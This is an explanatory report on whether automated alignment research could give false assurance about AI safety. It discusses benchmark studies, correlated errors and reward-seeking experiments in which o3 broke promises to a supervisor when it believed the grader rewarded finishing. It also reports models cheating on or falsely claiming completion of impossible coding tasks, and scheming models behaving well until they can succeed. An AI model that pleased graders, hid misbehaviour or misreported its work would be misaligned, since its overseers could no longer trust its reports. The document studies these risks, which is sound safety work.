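Search can help find contradictions in the rules developers write for AI models. In October 2025, Anthropic reported generating more than 300,000 questions that forced models to choose between values, and finding thousands of cases where the developers' rules contradicted themselves or were ambiguous. Anyone can confirm a contradiction once it is found, but rules can be consistent and still be bad.

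The best evidence on who should design measures comes from the October 2026 study that introduced HackBench. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta asked the company's Muse Spark 1.1 to build benchmarks for AI research agents and improve them over ten rounds. The tasks had to be hard for AI models, including Muse Spark 1.1 itself. Since an impossible task is also hard, AI judges checked each version for validity, correctness, feasibility and usefulness. The table shows the models' scores on the final versions, where a lower score means a harder benchmark.

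| Human guidance | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron, not used in the search | Claude Opus 5, not used in the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed plan and chosen sources | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The benchmark in the last two rows tests whether a scientist's reply to a reviewer answers the criticism. The first row is a single run in which the agent chose its own subject. People supplied source material along with the detailed plan, so the plan may not explain all of the gain. On a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, detailed guidance lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

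In a third, cleaner comparison, Li, Jin and colleagues let one run continue for five rounds until it stalled, then split it into two copies. A person gave one copy three instructions, such as to use complete source files instead of excerpts. Muse Spark scored 64.2 on the best benchmark from that copy and 88.1 on the best from the copy that got no help.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that human research ideas didn't help agents whose benchmarks were already fixed. Together, the two studies suggest that people currently add most by deciding what to measure and how, and less by suggesting ways to raise the score. This may not last, since Muse Spark 1.1 was no longer Meta's best model when the study came out, and Arcadia Impact's agents had designed useful harder tests by themselves. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives a reason to be cautious about leaving the choice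 of measures to agents, because a flaw in a measure affects all the later research that tries to improve scores on it.

### Does skill at easily checked tasks carry over?

AI models learn most reliably from tasks that a computer can mark, but alignment research also needs judgement that no computer can mark. Developers hope that training models on computer-marked tasks will also improve this judgement. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis is discouraging because the proof was valid but the written explanation was unreadable.

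*Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that people can easily judge ordinary writing, so models have had good feedback on it. The fact that models write well on many other subjects may therefore be weaker evidence that skill carries over than some people think. The paper also describes a circular problem, which is that researchers can measure whether a skill has carried over to a task only if they can mark that task. It suggests experimenting on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and on research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. In both cases someone knows the answer and can check how well less informed judges do.

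A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubts that feedback from experiments and proofs is enough even for ordinary empirical work, because researchers need conceptual judgement to notice when an experiment isn't measuring what they think it is. They can't learn that judgement from the same experiment's score.

Jan Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he accepts that research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, might become a bottleneck. He suggests that models could work around this by trying many ideas that a person with better taste would skip, then repeating the experiments with the most interesting results several times. Massalin's program also relied on many trials rather than insight. But it had a quick and reliable test, and repeating an experiment doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing.

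## Whether automated alignment research would give false assurance

When many experiments share the same flaw, a wrong conclusion can look well supported. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could in this way produce a convincing case that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if none of the agents tried to sabotage the research.

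### The argument

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people align the next. Research on a new model ends in a safety assessment, which estimates how likely the model is to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model and uses it to help align its successor. A mistake at any stage can therefore affect all the later ones. For example, if each assessment had a 2% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model, and these chances were independent, ten assessments would have an 18% chance of including at least one such mistake.

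Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a case in which people believe they have aligned a model but have not. They leave out other cases, where the plan fails because the first agents were already scheming or because nobody found a way to align the next model.

The argument starts from the fact that nobody can safely measure a very capable model's alignment directly, because that would mean putting the model where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. Researchers therefore have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models with planted faults, and measurements of a model's internal activity.

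Someone must then judge what the proxies show about the new model. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a hard-to-supervise task, because there are no clear criteria for a right answer and human judgement about such questions is often systematically wrong. They give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Physicists eventually corrected the mistake through experiments and a better theory. Researchers in fields whose hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology, have corrected their mistakes less reliably.

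Training agents on human feedback rewards research that looks right to reviewers. It discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss, so the remaining errors are concentrated where review is weakest, and f in the false-acceptance formula rises as training continues. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents also produce work faster than people can read it carefully, and they may eventually use arguments that people cannot follow.

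Finally, the agents' errors are likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share weights and training. Even if every study is sound, people who treat the studies as independent will be too confident in the overall assessment.

Current models sometimes produce misleading work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. People can still catch many of these errors fairly easily. Bowkis and colleagues argue that false assurance could happen, but they don't estimate how likely it is.

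### Ten studies that share an assumption

A simple calculation shows how much correlated errors can matter. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. They run several studies, each of which always clears an honest model and has a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a scheming one. In one case, the studies' errors are independent. In the other, all the studies rest on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and if it is false, every study clears every model. Each study alone is equally reliable in both cases.

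| Studies that clear the model | Chance it is scheming, with independent errors | Chance it is scheming, with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.3% |
| 10 | about 1 in 40 billion | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 1.2% |

When the studies share the assumption, ten are only about twice as reassuring as one, and another 990 add almost no further reassurance. Someone who wrongly treated the ten as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 500 million.

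Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all rely on the persona selection model, roughly the theory that training picks out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. Reviewers could easily spot that assumption, but others may be harder to see. Correlated errors can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible would fail at once. People could instead base the assessment on a few key studies, but if an agent chose those studies, people would have to trust its choice.

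AI models already make correlated errors. Iyengar found that many wrong mathematics answers got past most of the eight models judging them. Using models from several companies would probably reduce the correlation, but those models learn from much of the same text, and the research methods and human reviewers might still be the same.

### Unsafe feedback

Scientists often discover a shared error when something that depends on it fails. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the alignment team at the same institute, argues that alignment researchers may not be able to learn this way. The most direct tests are often the most dangerous. Giving a drug to patients reveals more than testing it in a dish, but a patient may die if the drug fails. For a superhuman AI system, the most direct test would be to deploy it and see whether a catastrophe followed.

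Capabilities research gets safer feedback than alignment research. A company that wants an AI system to make money can test it first with a simulated trading account, then with a real one, and then by letting it run a business. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but the company can usually survive a failure and try again. A new research idea may be hard to judge by reading it, but good ideas eventually lead to better benchmark scores. Capabilities research could still produce a misaligned system, but the note argues that the feedback itself is not dangerous. If this difference in feedback persists, AI could speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, and alignment could fall behind even if the problem is solvable.

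How much this matters depends partly on how different each new model is from the last. If the difference is small, experience with the old model is useful evidence about the new one, and a mistake is more likely to cause a limited incident that people can learn from. A commenter on the note argued that AI progress has been fast but continuous, and that the gaps between models have shrunk as companies release them more often. This argument is weaker for a scheming model, because it might behave well through many small steps and act only once it was likely to succeed.

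### Leike's case for automation

Jan Leike, who now works on alignment at Anthropic, has long argued that evaluating research is easier than producing it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he acknowledged that evaluation isn't always easier. For example, signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. But he claimed that evaluation is easier for academic research, including alignment research.

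Leike has since qualified this. He wrote on X in April that most alignment research "is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating" (Leike, 2026), which is why Anthropic gave its automated researchers the weak-to-strong problem.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, January 2026) argues for automating alignment research without assuming that evaluation is always easy. As in OpenAI's 2022 plan, people would build a trustworthy AI system that is as good as they are at alignment research, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Alignment researchers could read and understand this system's work because it would be in their own field. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a system at their level should be able to as well.

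Leike also points to progress in Anthropic's automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models from May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Audit scores could improve just because a model has learned to recognise tests. But when Anthropic removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect a test, the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned.

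This is a reasonable reply to the most pessimistic reading of Bowkis and colleagues' argument, but it applies mainly to systems at about human level. Leike accepts that today's methods depend on people understanding what models produce and won't work the same way once people can't. His team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and made little progress. He suspects that the tasks for which the team had reliable answers didn't benefit from reasoning, so methods based on reasoning couldn't help.

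Even when AI is only at the human level, a reviewer who can read its study may still miss what is wrong with it. Leike thinks decisions requiring research taste take up only a small fraction of his team's time. A commenter on the post replied that smaller judgements occur throughout the work, such as how to structure code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. People couldn't check all of these separately. How serious this is depends on how many of them affect a study's conclusion, which neither Leike nor the commenter estimates.

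### Carlsmith's route through empirical research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests automating the parts of the field that people can evaluate best, then using them to make progress on the rest. Much alignment research resembles biology or physics in that experiments can show an idea is wrong. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate such sciences, so they will probably work hard on evaluating the results. Other alignment research, such as identifying new threats or combining evidence into a safety assessment, is conceptual. In fields that can't rely on experiments, such as philosophy, disagreements have often lasted for centuries.

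Carlsmith proposes using large amounts of automated empirical research to find out which methods help people judge conceptual work. One experiment would test whether physicists from other fields could reach recent results in string theory by using a model that had never seen those results. Another would plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helped people find mistakes they had previously missed.

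People can also evaluate the process that produced a piece of work. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because few people could invent one so consistent. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Likewise, researchers who can't fully check an agent's work might still trust it if they understood how the agent behaves in similar situations or what it was trying to do. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build a human-level automated researcher without major conceptual advances, but accepts that assessing its safety would be partly a conceptual task.

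In the discussion of the essay, a critic objected that checkable progress is enough only if the progress people need is checkable. The critic's example was the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemicals, which some sources give as one millisecond and others as ten. The critic believes the shorter figure actually measures how quickly the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells, so repeating both experiments would only confirm both numbers.

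Carlsmith answered that people could probably test this explanation once an AI system had suggested it. The critic agreed that people can usually confirm a specific omission when an AI reviewer points one out. But if the reviewer reports that nothing is missing, people can't confirm that in the same way. Showing that a model has no failures is difficult for the same reason.

Carlsmith replied that other fields have this problem too. A company that asks an AI system for a better network architecture can test the suggestion, but can't tell whether the system could have offered a better one. The comparison is reassuring about the amount of useful research that agents will produce, but less so about safety assessments. A company that misses a better architecture loses some efficiency, but one that misses a serious threat in a safety assessment may deploy a dangerous model.

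### Whether people would do any better

Human researchers rely on the same proxies, share assumptions and sometimes prefer convincing work to correct work. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and claim only that errors in automated research are likely to be harder to find. They give reasons for this but no measurements. Even flawed automated research might improve the assessment of a new model if people would otherwise have to rush it.

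Carlsmith points out that people often have good evidence that a colleague is honestly trying to get the right answer. They may have less evidence of this for an AI agent, so they would need to check its work more strictly. If human and automated research were equally unreliable, that would be a reason to distrust a low estimate of risk from either.

### A model trained to please its grader

The best new evidence concerns the claim that training pushes models towards whatever their evaluators approve of. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied a version of OpenAI's o3 at several stages of reinforcement learning, without safety training. They wanted to know how far its behaviour depended on what it believed its grader rewarded. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output. If the grader and the developers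 want the same thing, a model that follows the grader looks just like one that follows the developers. The researchers therefore gave the model beliefs that set the two against each other:

1. Write two sets of artificial documents, in the style of news articles and academic papers. In one set, graders reward finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
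2. Train one copy of the model on each set.
3. Give both copies a coding task in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but can't finish the task without it.
4. Compare how often the two copies break the promise.

They instilled the beliefs through training because a model might not believe a statement in its instructions, or might treat it as a test.

| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
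|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The grader's influence on harmless choices of coding style also tended to grow when averaged over 14 coding tests, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents instead set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less during training. This suggests the model had not simply become more obedient to everyone.

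In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) checked the method by training three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. They report that on short programming tasks the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a reward-hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5.

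These results support two parts of the false-assurance argument. Training can make a model's behaviour depend more on what it thinks its evaluator wants, which could lead it to make the kinds of errors that reviewers tend to miss. Good behaviour in a test may also be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, since the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The experiment doesn't show that reviewers would miss the resulting errors in research, or that different agents would make the same ones. Today's released models may also behave differently, because they are newer and have had safety training.

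### How well reviewers catch errors

Bowkis and colleagues suggest a direct test in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. For now, the evidence comes from related tasks. Both people and models missed problems, such as errors in GenProg's patches and cheating in HackBench, but experts who re-graded mathematics solutions caught far more errors than language models did.

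None of these studies compares AI-written alignment research with similar work by people, so they don't show whether errors are harder to find in the AI-written research.

Benchmarks can reduce the reliance on reviewers. In Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, benchmark scores determined which methods won, so an agent couldn't succeed just by writing a persuasive paper. People still have to judge what a better score implies about models and situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

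### Learning from easier tasks

Human ratings of hard-to-supervise work are unreliable, so collecting more of them won't solve the problem. One alternative is to train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it learns what makes models behave honestly, and then ask it to design a better test. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may only learn to predict their results.

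Carlsmith suggests studying how skills carry over between several levels of difficulty. Suppose people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2, which would give some evidence about how well it would do on level 3. This assumes that the step from level 2 to level 3 is similar to the step from level 1 to level 2. The method also fails if the agent deliberately behaves well only on work it knows people can check. A good theory of how training generalises would make such predictions safer, but Bowkis and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

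### Breaking a judgement into parts

The other main approach is to divide a hard question into smaller ones that people can answer more reliably, as debate does. Some of the smaller questions will still require difficult judgements, such as how far results from a deliberately flawed model apply to a new one. Dividing the question helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but it may not help enough if the judges lack the necessary background. Carlsmith doubts that a huge team of ordinary online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if each person checked only a small part.

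Combining the answers is also difficult. Suppose a safety assessment depends on ten claims, and judges correctly give each one a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 60% if they are independent, 95% if they are always true or false together, and 50% if no two are ever false together. The ten answers are therefore not enough to calculate the overall risk. Bowkis and colleagues note that existing methods such as debate don't handle this well, because they mostly assume that the conclusion follows logically from the parts. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertainties depend on one another, but someone has to identify a dependency before it can be added to the diagram.

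Bowkis and colleagues also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original research. The first agent's score would depend on how accurate those predictions were. People would have less to review and fewer correlations to consider. But if the original studies shared a false assumption, the first agent could score well by producing studies that repeat their wrong conclusions.
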